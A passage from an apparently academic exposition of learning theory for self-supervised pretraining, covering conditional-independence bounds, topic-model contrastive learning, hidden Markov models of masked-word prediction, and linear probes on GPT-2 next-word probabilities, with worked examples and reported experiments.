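Two classes with the same average target, such as the meadows and forests in the colouring example, give A two equal rows, so its rank is below k. The rank can also be below k when all the averages differ. For example, three classes with average targets (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) give A rank 2. An input that certainly belongs to the middle class yields the prediction (1, 1), and so does an input that belongs to each of the outer classes with probability one half. A linear probe can still classify inputs whose class is certain, but it cannot recover the class probabilities of ambiguous ones.

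The condition also excludes the four crossed clusters at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because as average targets they form a matrix of rank 2, and four classes require rank 4. When the four averages are linearly independent, p(x₁) is a linear function of the prediction, and so is the probability of any group of classes, since it is a sum of entries of p(x₁).

If the probe can also add a constant, rank k − 1 is enough, because the k posterior probabilities sum to one and any k − 1 of them determine the last. The following example relies on this.

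### Two Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a label Y that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given Y, the two parts are independent Gaussian vectors with means $Y\mu_1$ and $Y\mu_2$ and unit variance in every coordinate.

Let X₁ be one-dimensional with μ₁ = 1, so that its class means are 1 and −1. The posterior probability of Y = 1 is then $1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$. At x₁ = 0.5 it equals 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for the other class, and the best prediction is

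$$\psi^*(0.5)=0.73\,\mu_2-0.27\,\mu_2=0.46\,\mu_2.$$

The average label at this point is also 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. At x₁ = 2, the posterior is 0.98 and the prediction is 0.96 μ₂. The average label is an S-shaped function of x₁, but it always equals the coefficient of μ₂ in the prediction, so a linear map can recover it from the prediction.

The prediction of X₂ can be a better representation than X₂ itself. X₂ contains random noise around $\pm\mu_2$, and the average label is again an S-shaped function of X₂. The network cannot predict this noise from X₁, so the best prediction leaves it out.

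In this example, a straight boundary in X₁ separates the classes about as well as possible, so the only benefit of pretraining is that fewer labels are needed. If X₁ has fifty coordinates, a classifier trained on it must learn the direction of μ₁ in fifty dimensions. The predictions all lie on the line through μ₂, so a classifier trained on them needs labels only to determine the sign and scale of a single number.

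### The number of labels

The *excess risk* of a probe is its average squared distance from the best possible prediction of the label, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1]$. Assume that the network has learned ψ* exactly from unlimited unlabelled data, and fit the probe by least squares on n₂ labelled examples. Lee and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{k}{n_2}\,\sigma^2\right).$$

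Here σ² measures how much the label varies once X₁ is known, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

The k comes from the rank of the representation. Although ψ*(x₁) may have thousands of coordinates, it is a weighted average of k class means, so a probe can vary its predictions in only k independent ways. The squared label noise sums to about $n_2\sigma^2$ over the training set, and a least-squares fit absorbs only the part that lies within these k dimensions, about $k\sigma^2$. Dividing this by n₂ gives the rate.

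Least squares on the raw input has an error of about $d_1\sigma^2/n_2$ when n₂ is much larger than d₁, the number of coordinates of X₁. With 10,000 pixels and ten classes, pretraining therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of a thousand. The error of a deep network trained from scratch has no such simple formula, so in that case the comparison is only between upper bounds.

If there are s labels per class, then n₂ = ks and the bound becomes σ²/s, which depends on the number of labels per class, as in few-shot tests. But the bound holds only if n₂ is much larger than $\rho^4\big(k+\log(1/\delta)\big)$, where 1 − δ is the confidence and ρ measures how heavy the tails of the rescaled representation are. With a thousand equally likely classes that X₁ identifies with certainty, each rescaled coordinate is about 32 for one input in a thousand and zero for the rest, so ρ² is at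 least 72 and ρ⁴k is more than five million. Yet a single label per class would be enough, because all inputs of a class share one representation. With ten such classes, ρ⁴k is only about 33, so the theorem fits tasks with few classes much better than it fits ImageNet.

For classification, an appendix turns the result into a bound on the logistic loss that contains the square root of the excess risk, so halving that term takes about four times as many labels.

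The lemma treats the predicted patch as the representation, but practitioners usually discard the last layers, called the *decoder*, and keep the output of an earlier layer. Lee and colleagues justify using the earlier layer by noting that if X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent, so are X₁ and any function of X₂. We can then treat the encoder as predicting the result of applying the decoder's inverse to the target. This argument requires the decoder to have an inverse that does not greatly magnify small errors, and ordinary decoders may not have one.

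### When CI holds only approximately

The main theorem relaxes CI by adding a hidden variable Z with m possible values, such as the style of a building in a task that paints in its front. The pair $\bar Y=(Y,Z)$ then has km values. The remaining violation of CI is

$$\varepsilon_{CI}^2=\mathbb{E}_{X_1}\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1]-\mathbb{E}_{\bar Y}\big[\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid\bar Y]\,\big|\,X_1\big]\Big\|^2.$$

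The first term inside the norm is the best prediction of X₂ from X₁. The second term uses X₁ only to estimate the probability of each combination of class and hidden value, then averages the mean X₂ for each combination, weighted by those probabilities. If the two predictions agree for every input, ε_CI is zero.

The theorem also needs a measure of how strongly the target responds to the hidden values. Let φ be the vector with a one at the position of the current value of $\bar Y$ and zeros elsewhere. Then β is defined by

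$$\frac1\beta=\Big\|\,\Sigma_{Y\varphi}\,\Sigma_{X_2\varphi}^{\dagger}\Big\|,$$

where $\Sigma_{Y\varphi}$ and $\Sigma_{X_2\varphi}$ contain the covariances of φ with the label and with the target, and the dagger marks a generalised inverse. In the two-Gaussian example, β is simply the length of μ₂, or half the distance between the two average targets. A small β means that the probe has to magnify small differences in the prediction, and it magnifies the errors with them.

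Finally, let $\varepsilon_{pre}^2$ be the average squared distance between the trained network's output and the ideal prediction ψ*. With high probability,

$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\sigma^2\,\frac{d_2}{n_2}+\frac{\varepsilon_{CI}^2}{\beta^2}+\frac{\varepsilon_{pre}^2}{\beta^2}\right).$$

The term with n₂ is the error from fitting the probe on a limited number of labels. It contains d₂ instead of k because violating CI can spread the representation over all the coordinates of X₂. Keeping only the km strongest directions of the representation replaces d₂ with km. The other two terms do not shrink as labels accumulate, so the error of a probe on a frozen encoder levels off. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the remaining error may require retraining the encoder on the labels.

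The Gaussian example shows the size of these terms when the target copies part of the visible input. Let X₂ be the mixture $(1-\alpha)\hat X_2+\alpha X_1$, where $\hat X_2$ satisfies CI and both parts are one-dimensional with class means ±1. The best prediction becomes $(1-\alpha)\tanh(x_1)+\alpha x_1$, where the second term comes from copying the input rather than guessing the class. The violation is $\varepsilon_{CI}^2\approx0.55\,\alpha^2$, and β = 1. At α = 0.2 the theorem allows an extra error of about 0.02.

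At α = 1 the target is a copy of X₁, and the bound allows an error of 0.55. Always predicting zero gives the same error, so the bound is useless here. Yet the best linear probe on X₁ has an error of only 0.05, because the S-shaped curve is nearly straight where most of the data lie. The pretext task may therefore still work when ε_CI is too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

### The price of hidden variables

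We can always make CI exact by choosing a large enough Z. In the extreme case, Z contains X₁ and X₂ themselves, so once Z is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. The rank condition keeps this from making the theorem trivial. It now applies to all km combinations of class and hidden value, so X₂ must have at least km coordinates, and the number of labels needed grows in proportion to km.

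The value of m grows quickly with the number of hidden details. Five architectural styles, ten camera positions and ten window layouts give m = 500. With ten kinds of building, km is 5,000, more than the 4,096 pixels of a 64 × 64 greyscale patch. Even with a larger patch, the task would need thousands of labels, so the saving in labels depends on whether a short list of hidden values explains most of the dependence between the two parts. Lee and colleagues find such a list for documents generated from a mixture of topics. They also extend the analysis to a method without negative examples that is related to SimSiam, which matches two altered views of an image.

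The hidden variable need not contain the label. An appendix allows any discrete $\bar Y$ and adds a penalty that grows as $\bar Y$ predicts the label less well. For film reviews, $\bar Y$ could be the film, provided that the film largely determines the reviewer's verdict. The penalty is small if the two parts together nearly determine the label and X₂ alone predicts it almost as well as both do. This condition resembles Kakade and Foster's 2007 assumption for two views, and here it replaces part of the CI assumption.

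### Simulations, portraits and film reviews

The simulations use the mixture $(1-\alpha)\hat X_2+\alpha X_1$ described above, with X₁ in 50 dimensions and X₂ in 40. Lee and colleagues placed the class centres at random, learned the prediction from 4,000 unlabelled pairs and fitted the probe on 1,000 labelled examples. The test error rose linearly with the number of classes k, as the theorem predicts. It also rose linearly with ε_CI as they increased α, but the bound contains ε_CI², so the agreement here is looser. In another test, with two classes and exact CI, the error fell in proportion to 1/n₂, and the probe on the prediction always had a lower error than a linear model on X₁.

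Lee and colleagues then used real photographs, without enforcing CI. The Yearbook dataset contains portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 2013, and the downstream task is to predict the year. They resized the portraits to 128 × 128 pixels, cut out the central 64 × 64 square containing the face as X₂, and trained a network to fill it in from the surrounding border, X₁. They then trained a linear model to predict the year from the filled-in faces, using a smaller labelled set.

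The main comparison was with ResNet-18, a common image network with about as many parameters as the painting network, trained on the rim with the labels alone. With the full labelled training set, its average error was 6.89 years, close to the best results of the time. With fewer labels, the linear model on the painted faces dated the portraits more accurately than either a linear model or ResNet-18 trained directly on the images. This 2021 test on one dataset shows that a pretext task can reduce the number of labels needed on natural images, but not that CI is the reason, since the rim and the face also share the sitter's sex, hair colour and lighting.

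Comparing two labels comes closer to testing the mechanism. Using linear functions throughout, Lee and colleagues measured the dependence between rim and face that remains after conditioning on the label, and found 9.32 for the sitter's gender and 8.15 for the date. Predicting gender from the painted faces also gave a larger error than predicting date, after both labels were rescaled to the same variance. This order is consistent with the theory, but two labels cannot establish a trend.

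For text, they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains rated sentences from film reviews. The input X₁ recorded which of 13,848 words a review contained, and the target X₂ was a 300-dimensional average of random word vectors from another review. To enforce CI, they drew both reviews independently from the same class, positive or negative. In a second version, they drew both from the same one of five finer ratings, which act as hidden values. Both representations classified sentiment better than the plain word counts, most clearly with few labels, and the version with exact CI given the two-way label did better than the one with five ratings. As with the paired images from CIFAR-100, the pairs already contained label information, so the experiment tests the mathematics rather than learning without labels.

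### Can labelled data enforce CI?

If CI rarely holds by itself, a natural remedy is to spend some labels on creating it before pretraining begins. Teng, Huang and He (2021), in *Can Pretext-Based Self-Supervised Learning Be Boosted by Downstream Data?*, studied a *processor* f that transforms the visible input so that f(X₁) and X₂ no longer share anything beyond the label. In place of full independence they ask only for zero correlation given Y. Random noise would satisfy this requirement, so they also require f(X₁) to predict the label as well as possible through a linear map. Their training loss combines the two aims:

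$$\mathbb{E}\big\|Y-W_Yf(X_1)\big\|^2-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big\|X_2-W_2f(X_1)\big\|^2.$$

The matrices $W_Y$ and $W_2$ are the best linear predictors for the current f. The loss is low if f(X₁) predicts the label well and the pretext target badly, and λ sets the balance between these two goals. For some distributions, minimising this loss with unlimited data yields a processor that meets both requirements.

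Training the processor with few labels can fail completely. If f(X₁) has $d_f$ coordinates and fewer than $d_f$ labelled examples are available to train the processor, a linear map can typically fit all of those labels exactly, even if f(X₁) carries no information about the class. The label term then no longer distinguishes good processors from useless ones, and the remaining term favours a processor that discards everything related to X₂, including the class. Teng and colleagues proved that for some distributions every minimiser fails at least one requirement, even with infinitely many unlabelled examples. Collecting more labels afterwards does not help, because the processor has already removed the information. They also proved that more flexible processors can need more labels.

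Their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, used rotation prediction, in which a network guesses how far a picture has been rotated. They pretrained the network on 30,000 unlabelled images and fitted a linear classifier on its features. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for two network sizes, with 15,000 labels for training the processor.

| Network | Standard pretraining | Processor, λ = 0.001 | Processor, λ = 1 | Processor, λ = 10 |
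|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 74.3 | 44.5 | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| Double size | 77.9 | 38.7 | 26.9 | 16.9 |

The processor greatly reduced accuracy in every case, but a shortage of labels may not be the main reason. Raising the number of labels for the processor from 1,000 to 15,000 improved accuracy only from 42.5% to 44.5%. Even with λ = 0.001, which almost removes the penalty, the method lost 30 points, so some of the loss probably comes from training the first layers separately and then freezing them.

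The prediction lemma does not cover the baseline itself. The rotation angle is random and independent of the class, so the average target is the same for all ten classes and the rank condition fails as badly as possible. The output of an ideal rotation predictor would contain no information about the class, yet a linear classifier on the network's features reached 74%. The useful information must have arisen in the intermediate layers for reasons the lemma does not explain.

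Park, Jung and Park (2025), in *CIMAGE*, tried to enforce CI without true labels. They cluster the nodes of a graph, such as a network of linked documents, and treat the confident cluster assignments as stand-in labels. They then split the learned features into two groups that are roughly independent given the cluster, and train the network to predict one group from the other. The method ranked higher on average than its competitors across seven benchmarks, but it also uses a clustering loss and reconstructs missing links during training, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of CI. Because the two groups are roughly independent given the clusters rather than the true classes, the split helps with the real task only to the extent that the clusters match the classes.

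### Likelihood training and the "informative" condition

A similar saving in labels is possible without any CI between two parts of the input. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, assume a hidden variable z that links the input x to the label y, and require x and y to be independent given z. Pretraining fits a probability model of the unlabelled data by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. Labelled examples then select a predictor on top of the fitted model. With n₁ unlabelled and n₂ labelled examples, the excess risk is at most about

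$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{C_\Phi}{n_1}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_\Psi}{n_2}},$$

where $C_\Phi$ measures the richness of the class of data models and $C_\Psi$ that of the class of predictors. Learning from labels alone gives $\sqrt{C_{\Phi\circ\Psi}/n_2}$, with the complexity of both classes together. As in the theorem of Lee and colleagues, unlabelled data pay for the expensive search.

The factor κ comes from what Ge and colleagues call the *informative* condition. Under this condition, any model that nearly matches the distribution of the unlabelled data also nearly matches the true relation between x and z, with an error at most κ times as large. The model may still differ from the true relation in ways that the downstream predictor can undo. For example, it may number two clusters in the wrong order, because unlabelled data do not determine the order, but a classifier can swap the numbers.

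Some condition of this kind is necessary. For example, suppose that z = Ax for an unknown matrix A, and that x follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The distribution of x does not depend on A, so no amount of unlabelled data helps to find z.

The condition does hold when the data form k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions and each label depends on the cluster. The number of labels needed then scales with k instead of dk, a thousandfold reduction for d = 1,000. But the proof requires the cluster centres to be at least $100\sqrt{d\log k}$ apart, which is about 4,800 standard deviations for ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Two points from the same cluster are typically about 45 standard deviations apart, so almost any clustering method would find these clusters without labels.

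## Predicting words: topics, hidden states and language models

The theorems so far assume that each input has one hidden class, or one of finitely many hidden values. But a text can mix topics in any proportion. A news article about a football club's debts, for example, is partly about sport and partly about finance. If every possible mixture counts as its own class, there are infinitely many classes, and no target has enough coordinates to satisfy the rank condition of the prediction lemma. Theories of text therefore characterize which functions of the hidden mixture a linear probe can recover, without requiring it to recover the full posterior.

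### Documents as mixtures of topics

A *topic model* generates documents from k topics, where topic j has a probability O(v | j) for every word v in the vocabulary. For each document, the model draws a mix π = (π₁, …, π_k) of non-negative shares that sum to one. For each position in the document, it draws a topic according to π and then a word from that topic. If the shares are 0.7 for sport and 0.3 for finance, about seven words in ten come from the sport topic. The model ignores word order. Given π, the words are independent of one another, so any two halves of a document satisfy conditional independence (CI).

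Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, built a contrastive pretext task on this property. A positive pair consists of the two halves of one document, and a negative pair joins the first half of one document to the second half of another. A network f(x, x′) receives one pair at a time, with an equal chance of either kind, and estimates the probability that the halves belong together. By Bayes' rule, the odds implied by the best possible estimate f* are

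$$g^*(x,x')=\frac{f^*(x,x')}{1-f^*(x,x')}=\frac{P(x,x')}{P(x)\,P(x')},$$

where P(x, x′) is the probability that x and x′ occur as halves of the same document.

If every document has a single topic, CI splits the numerator by topic:

$$g^*(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(j\mid x)\,\frac{P(x'\mid j)}{P(x')}\qquad\textbf{(CI)}$$

When the second half x′ is fixed, the fractions are constants, so the odds are a linear function of the topic posterior of x. Tosh and colleagues choose M fixed texts l₁, …, l_M, which they call *landmarks*, and represent x by the M numbers g*(x, l_i).

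For example, take two equally common topics, sport and finance, and the single-word landmark "match", which makes up 3% of the words in sport and 1% in finance. Dividing by its overall frequency of 2% gives fractions of 1.5 and 0.5. For a text that is about sport with probability 0.8, the odds are 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. Subtracting 0.5 recovers the probability of sport, here 0.8, for any text. With k topics, the landmarks must respond differently enough to all of them, which is the rank condition again, with landmarks in place of target coordinates.

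When documents mix topics, the probability of a one-word landmark is linear in the topic shares. Its odds then reveal the posterior average of the shares, E[π | x], but not how uncertain they are. Suppose one article is known to be half sport and half finance, while another is entirely about one of the two but so short that either is equally likely. Both have average shares of (0.5, 0.5), but the average of π₁π₂ is 0.25 for the first article and 0 for the second. The probability of a two-word landmark contains products of two shares, so its odds can differ between the two articles.

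Tosh and colleagues proved that with longer landmarks, suitably chosen and up to d words long, a linear probe can compute the posterior average of any polynomial of degree d in the shares. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function, so in principle the probe can approximate the posterior average of any continuous function of π. The proof assumes that each topic has an *anchor word*, which never occurs in another topic, and that documents containing some of every topic occur with positive probability. The landmarks are lists of anchor words, and there are $\binom{k+d}{d}$ of them for k topics. Twenty topics require 21 landmarks for the average shares, 231 for products of two shares and 1,771 for products of three.

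A trained network only approximates g*. In the journal version of the paper, Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu bound the resulting error for randomly drawn landmarks. Let ε be the amount by which the network's contrastive loss exceeds the minimum, and let θ hold the coefficients of the target function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error of the best linear probe is at most

$$\frac{\|\theta\|^2\,(1+g_{max})^4}{\sigma_{min}^2}\left(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{M}}\right).$$

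g_max is an upper limit on the odds, and σ_min measures how well the landmarks distinguish the topics. The error goes to zero as training improves and the number of landmarks grows, but the constants are very large. With twenty equally common topics and one topic per document, the odds can reach 20, so the factor $(1+g_{max})^4$ is 194,481. With 1,000 landmarks and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.09. Tosh and colleagues suspect that the bound depends on g_max much more strongly than necessary.

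### Labels needed for a topic task

A representation with 1,771 coordinates may need many labels, even if a good probe exists. Lee and colleagues obtained a small number of labels by restricting the task. In their version, X₁ and X₂ record the word frequencies in the two halves of a document, and the network predicts X₂ from X₁ under squared error. The expected frequency of each word is linear in the shares, so $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid\pi]=O\pi$, where O is the matrix with one column of word probabilities per topic. Because the halves are independent given π, the best prediction is

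$$\psi^*(x_1)=O\;\mathbb{E}[\pi\mid x_1].$$

This vector varies in only k independent ways, no matter how large the vocabulary is. So if the label is a linear function of π plus noise, the error from fitting the probe is about σ²k/n₂, as with k separate classes.

To derive this from their general theorem, Lee and colleagues had to replace π, which has infinitely many possible values, with a hidden variable that has k. Given x₁, the variable they constructed takes the value j with probability E[π_j | x₁], and the average target for that value is the word distribution of topic j. The sum of these averages, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly ψ*, so the violation ε_CI is zero. The two halves aren't fully independent given this variable, but the theorem requires only that the average target behave as if they were.

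Errors in solving the pretext task still matter. The theorem multiplies them by 1/β², where

$$\frac1\beta\;\le\;\frac{\kappa\,\|a\|}{\lambda_{min}(O)}.$$

The vector a holds the label's coefficients on the shares, λ_min(O) is the smallest singular value of O, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of E[ππᵀ]. Two topics with nearly the same vocabulary make λ_min(O) small, and a very rare topic makes κ large. Either can make β small.

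The restriction to linear labels excludes some ordinary questions, such as whether an article combines sport with finance. The answer depends on the product π₁π₂, and the two articles with average shares of (0.5, 0.5) would produce the same predicted word frequencies. A network that predicted the frequencies of word pairs would retain such products. Its output could vary in k(k + 1)/2 dimensions, or 210 for twenty topics, so the probe would need about ten times as many labels.

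### Recovering topics from generated and real documents

Tosh and colleagues generated documents from 20 known topics, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and tested whether trained networks could recover the topics. Guessing finds a document's main topic 5% of the time. When each document had one topic, the networks consistently found it. Recovery became harder as the documents mixed topics more evenly or the topics shared more words, and easier with more training documents. With topics fitted to real news articles and newsgroup posts, recovery was easier than in many of the synthetic settings, even though the vocabularies were three to four times as large. This may be because the fitted topics differed more from one another than most of the synthetic ones did.

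The evidence on real documents is mixed. Tosh and colleagues pretrained on 116,000 unlabelled articles from AG News, a collection of short articles in four categories (world, sport, business, and science and technology), then fitted a linear classifier on up to 4,000 labelled ones. The contrastive representation beat plain word counts, compressed word counts and a fitted topic model by wide margins when labels were few. It was only slightly better than the average of the article's word2vec vectors, an older type of word representation that a network learns by predicting neighbouring words.

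The theory does not easily explain why the fitted topic model did poorly, since that model estimates the topic shares directly. Tosh and colleagues suggest that short articles make topics hard to fit, or that the categories are not linear in the shares. Another possibility is that the contrastive network uses more than topics. A politician's name often recurs throughout an article, so the two halves remain dependent even when their topics are fixed, and the network can use the name.

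The contrastive representations did worse than word2vec at classifying the sentiment of IMDb film reviews. The fitted topic model also did less well on this task. Tosh and colleagues think that sentiment is less closely tied to topics than news categories are. If the hidden mix of topics mainly reflects genre and plot, a representation that recovers it perfectly could still omit whether the reviewer liked the film.

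The best-performing version also departs from the theorem. It computes the score of a pair as $f_1(x)^{\top}f_2(x')$ and uses $f_1(x)$ as the representation, without landmarks. The score approximates the logarithm of the odds, which is nearly linear in the odds only when they are close to 1. For odds of 1.3, the logarithm is 0.26 and the linear approximation, the odds minus 1, is 0.30. For odds of 20, they are 3.0 and 19. This version still classified better than the landmark version, despite having a higher contrastive loss. Within each version, accuracy rose as the loss fell during training, so the loss is useful for tracking one network's progress but a poor way to choose between the two designs.

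### Hidden states and the masked word

Topic models discard word order, which language models depend on. In *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, Wei, Xie and Ma (2022) study text generated by a *hidden Markov model*. Each position in the text has a hidden state, drawn according to fixed transition probabilities from the previous state, and each state emits a word according to its own distribution. The *emission matrix* W has one row per word, and each column holds one state's word probabilities.

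The pretext task is to predict a masked word from all the others, as in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Let $G_i(x)$ be the vector of probabilities that the model assigns to the words at position i. The analysis assumes that the model computes these probabilities exactly. Once the state H_i at that position is fixed, the word there is independent of the rest of the text, so

$$G_i(x)=W\;P[H_i\mid x_{-i}]\qquad\textbf{(CI)}$$

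where $x_{-i}$ stands for all the other words. The predicted word distribution is a linear image of the state posterior. This is the blend from the prediction lemma, with the columns of W as the class averages. But here CI is part of the model of text, and the hidden states need not be the labels.

A linear map can recover the posterior from the word distribution if the columns of W are linearly independent, which Wei and colleagues call the *non-degeneracy condition*. Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "film", and the state "praise" emits them with probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and the state "complaint" with (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). If praise is 75% likely given the other words, the model predicts (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Subtracting 0.1 from the first entry and dividing by 0.4 recovers the 0.75.

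Adding a third state, "mixed feelings", with probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) breaks the condition, because this column is the average of the other two. A text that certainly expresses mixed feelings then gives the same prediction as one that is equally likely to be praise or complaint.

In the theorem, the downstream label is the sign of a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities of the initial state H₀. To obtain these probabilities, the method adds a masked position before the text and applies a linear classifier to the word distribution predicted there. The hidden state at the added position is one step later in the chain than H₀, so its prior probabilities can differ from those of H₀, but rescaling each state's weight corrects for this. Training only a classifier on the outputs of a frozen model is called *head tuning*. The theorem shows that, under non-degeneracy, some linear head computes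 the label exactly.

The columns can be independent only if there are at least as many words as hidden states. Wei and colleagues expect more hidden states than words in realistic settings, because hidden Markov models predict language better when they have more states. A state that records grammar, subject and mood together has far more possible values than there are words in a vocabulary.

### Prompts and lasting memory

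*Prompt tuning* also keeps the pretrained weights frozen, but it learns a few extra input vectors and places them in front of the text. In the hidden Markov model, such a vector acts like an invented word whose probability under each state the designer can choose. Adding it changes the probabilities of the states that follow. Up to rescaling, the prompt multiplies each state's posterior probability given the text by that state's probability given the prompt. A prompt that rules out a state therefore removes that state's column from the prediction.

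The three states above show how this helps. Suppose the task is to decide whether praise is at least four times as likely as complaint. The answer is no for a text with probability 0.75 of praise and 0.25 of complaint, and yes for a text with equal chances of praise and mixed feelings. The prediction is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) for both texts, so no head can answer correctly for both. If a prompt rules out mixed feelings, the second text's prediction becomes (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) while the first's stays the same, and a linear head can separate them.

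In general, only the columns for the states that matter to the task now need to be independent. Wei and colleagues also require these states to be exactly the ones reachable in one step from some set of earlier states. If every state can follow every other, the prompt cannot exclude any states, and the theorem gives no advantage over head tuning.

A second model of text adds *memory cells*, whose values stay fixed throughout the text while the hidden state changes. In Wei and colleagues' example, a sentence about a cow in a pasture, one cell holds the subject, another the location and a third the sentiment. At each position, the hidden state selects a cell and a grammatical role, and the word depends on the cell, its content and the role. The downstream label depends on the posterior of a single cell, which for sentiment analysis would be the sentiment cell.

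Memory makes recovery easier because the cell can affect words throughout the text, and the classifier can select which positions to use. The word distribution at the position of an article such as "the" is nearly the same whatever location the cell contains. Under the original condition, this would make recovery fail. In the memory model, the columns need to be independent only for informative roles, such as nouns naming a place, as long as no combination of those columns can also be formed from the columns for other roles. An attention head scores the positions and averages over the highest-scoring ones, so it can use those that reveal the cell's content. The text must contain at least one position where the other words make it certain that the role is informative.

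Wei and colleagues tested these predictions with a small BERT-like model trained on artificial text with ten vocabulary symbols and between 4 and 30 hidden states. Prompt tuning beat head tuning for every number of hidden states, most clearly when there were more states than symbols. On text with a memory variable, head tuning reached nearly 100% accuracy throughout this range. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory variable, because the head also changed. The memory texts had an attention head over the whole sequence, while the ordinary texts had a linear head at the first position, a natural choice because their labels depended only on the first state.

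The theorems show that a suitable head or prompt exists but do not bound the number of labels needed to find it. They also assume that the predicted word probabilities are exact. If two columns of W are nearly linearly dependent, the map that undoes W magnifies errors in the predictions, as a small β does in Lee and colleagues' theorem.

### Tasks that a few next words can solve

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, drop the hidden variable. They study models that predict the next word, as GPT models do, and start by observing that many classification tasks can be rephrased as completing a sentence. For example, a film review followed by "This movie is" is probably positive if "great" is a likelier next word than "boring".

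Let $p^*_s$ be the vector of true next-word probabilities after a text s. A two-way task is *(τ, B)-natural* if some weight vector v, with no entry larger than B in absolute value, classifies the texts by the score $v^{\top}p^*_s$ with an average loss of at most τ. For a language model with predictions $p_s$, they proved that the best linear classifier on those predictions has a loss of at most

$$\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

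The symbols stand for the following quantities:

- τ is the loss that remains even with the true word probabilities. It is small if the next words reveal the label and the label itself is not ambiguous.
- B is the limit on the weights. It is small if words that indicate the label are common continuations.
- ε is the model's excess *cross-entropy*, the amount by which its average loss in predicting the next word exceeds that of the true probabilities.
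- γ compares the downstream texts with the pretraining texts. It is the largest number such that every text is at least γ times as likely in pretraining as in the task, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions coincide.

The proof takes the weights v that work for the true probabilities and applies them to the model's probabilities. The extra loss is at most the typical size of the error $v^{\top}(p_s-p^*_s)$. For a single text, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions by their difference in cross-entropy, limits the square of this error to 2B² times the text's excess cross-entropy. In the worst case, all the excess cross-entropy comes from the downstream texts, so its average over the task can be 1/γ times its average over the pretraining texts.

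A film review shows where the weights come from. Suppose that after the review and the added phrase, "great" has probability 0.06 and "boring" 0.02, while words such as "a" and "very", which say nothing about the verdict, share the other 0.92. Suppose also that 90% of reviews continued with "great" are positive, and 10% of those continued with "boring". The indicator words have a total probability of 0.08, so the probability that the review is positive is

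$$\frac{0.9\times0.06+0.1\times0.02}{0.08}=0.7.$$

The probabilities of the two verdicts differ by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A linear score gives the same number if "great" has weight (0.9 − 0.1)/0.08 = 10, "boring" has weight −10 and all other words have weight zero, since 10 × 0.06 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.4. These weights work for every review only if the indicator words always have roughly the same total probability. Without the added phrase, the next word would more often be "The" or "I", so the indicator words would be rarer. B is 10 here, but it would be 100 if they were ten times rarer.

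With B = 10 and γ = 1, keeping the second term of the bound below 0.1 requires ε below 0.00005. If such texts make up one in a thousand pretraining contexts, ε must be a thousand times smaller. The added phrase lowers B but can also lower γ, because few reviews on the web continue with exactly those words. Nobody knows the ε of a real model, since the true word probabilities are unknown, but such small values are implausible. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version with a refined γ that depends on how the model's errors are distributed. This γ can be close to 1 if the errors are no larger or more systematic on the downstream texts than elsewhere.

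In the hidden Markov model, Wei and colleagues derive from CI and non-degeneracy that the label is linear in the predicted word probabilities. Saunshi and colleagues instead assume this in their definition of a natural task, and prove that a linear classifier still works when the language model is imperfect. Their assumption has the advantage of being approximately testable on a trained model, without knowing the hidden states of English.

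### Indicator words in GPT-2

Saunshi and colleagues tested it on a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They fitted linear classifiers on several kinds of frozen output. The classifiers rated the sentiment of sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank on a two- or five-point scale and sorted AG News articles by topic. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Task | GPT-2's 768 features | Probabilities of up to 30 chosen words | One or two words per class | Random mixture of all word probabilities | Whole network retrained |
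|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 grades | 87.5 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 67.5 | 91.4 |
| Same, with added phrase | 89.4 | 85.4 | 79.1 | 76.4 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment, 5 grades | 49.2 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 23.1 | 50.2 |
| Same, with added phrase | 49.4 | 47.6 | 40.3 | 28.8 | 53.5 |
| AG News | 90.7 | 83.8 | 75.4 | 58.5 | 94.5 |
| Same, with added phrase | 91.1 | 86.1 | 75.1 | 63.7 | 94.4 |

A classifier given only the probabilities of about thirty relevant words scores within two to seven points of one given the full features, and adding a phrase narrows the gap, as the role of B suggests. A random mixture of all the word probabilities, compressed to 768 numbers, does much worse, so the useful information lies in particular words. These results support the claim that the tasks are approximately natural. They are weaker evidence about few-shot learning, because the sentiment classifiers had 6,900 labelled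 sentences. Choosing thirty words by hand also adds knowledge of the task that a probe on the full vocabulary would have to learn from the labels.

GPT-2's features perform better than the theory can explain. A model with 768 features and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words can't represent every distribution over next words. At its optimum, it gets right only the average of the vectors it assigns to the possible next words. Saunshi and colleagues proved their bound for this average vector, provided that the task's weights v are similar for words with similar vectors. On two-class sentiment classification, the average vector reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the features themselves.

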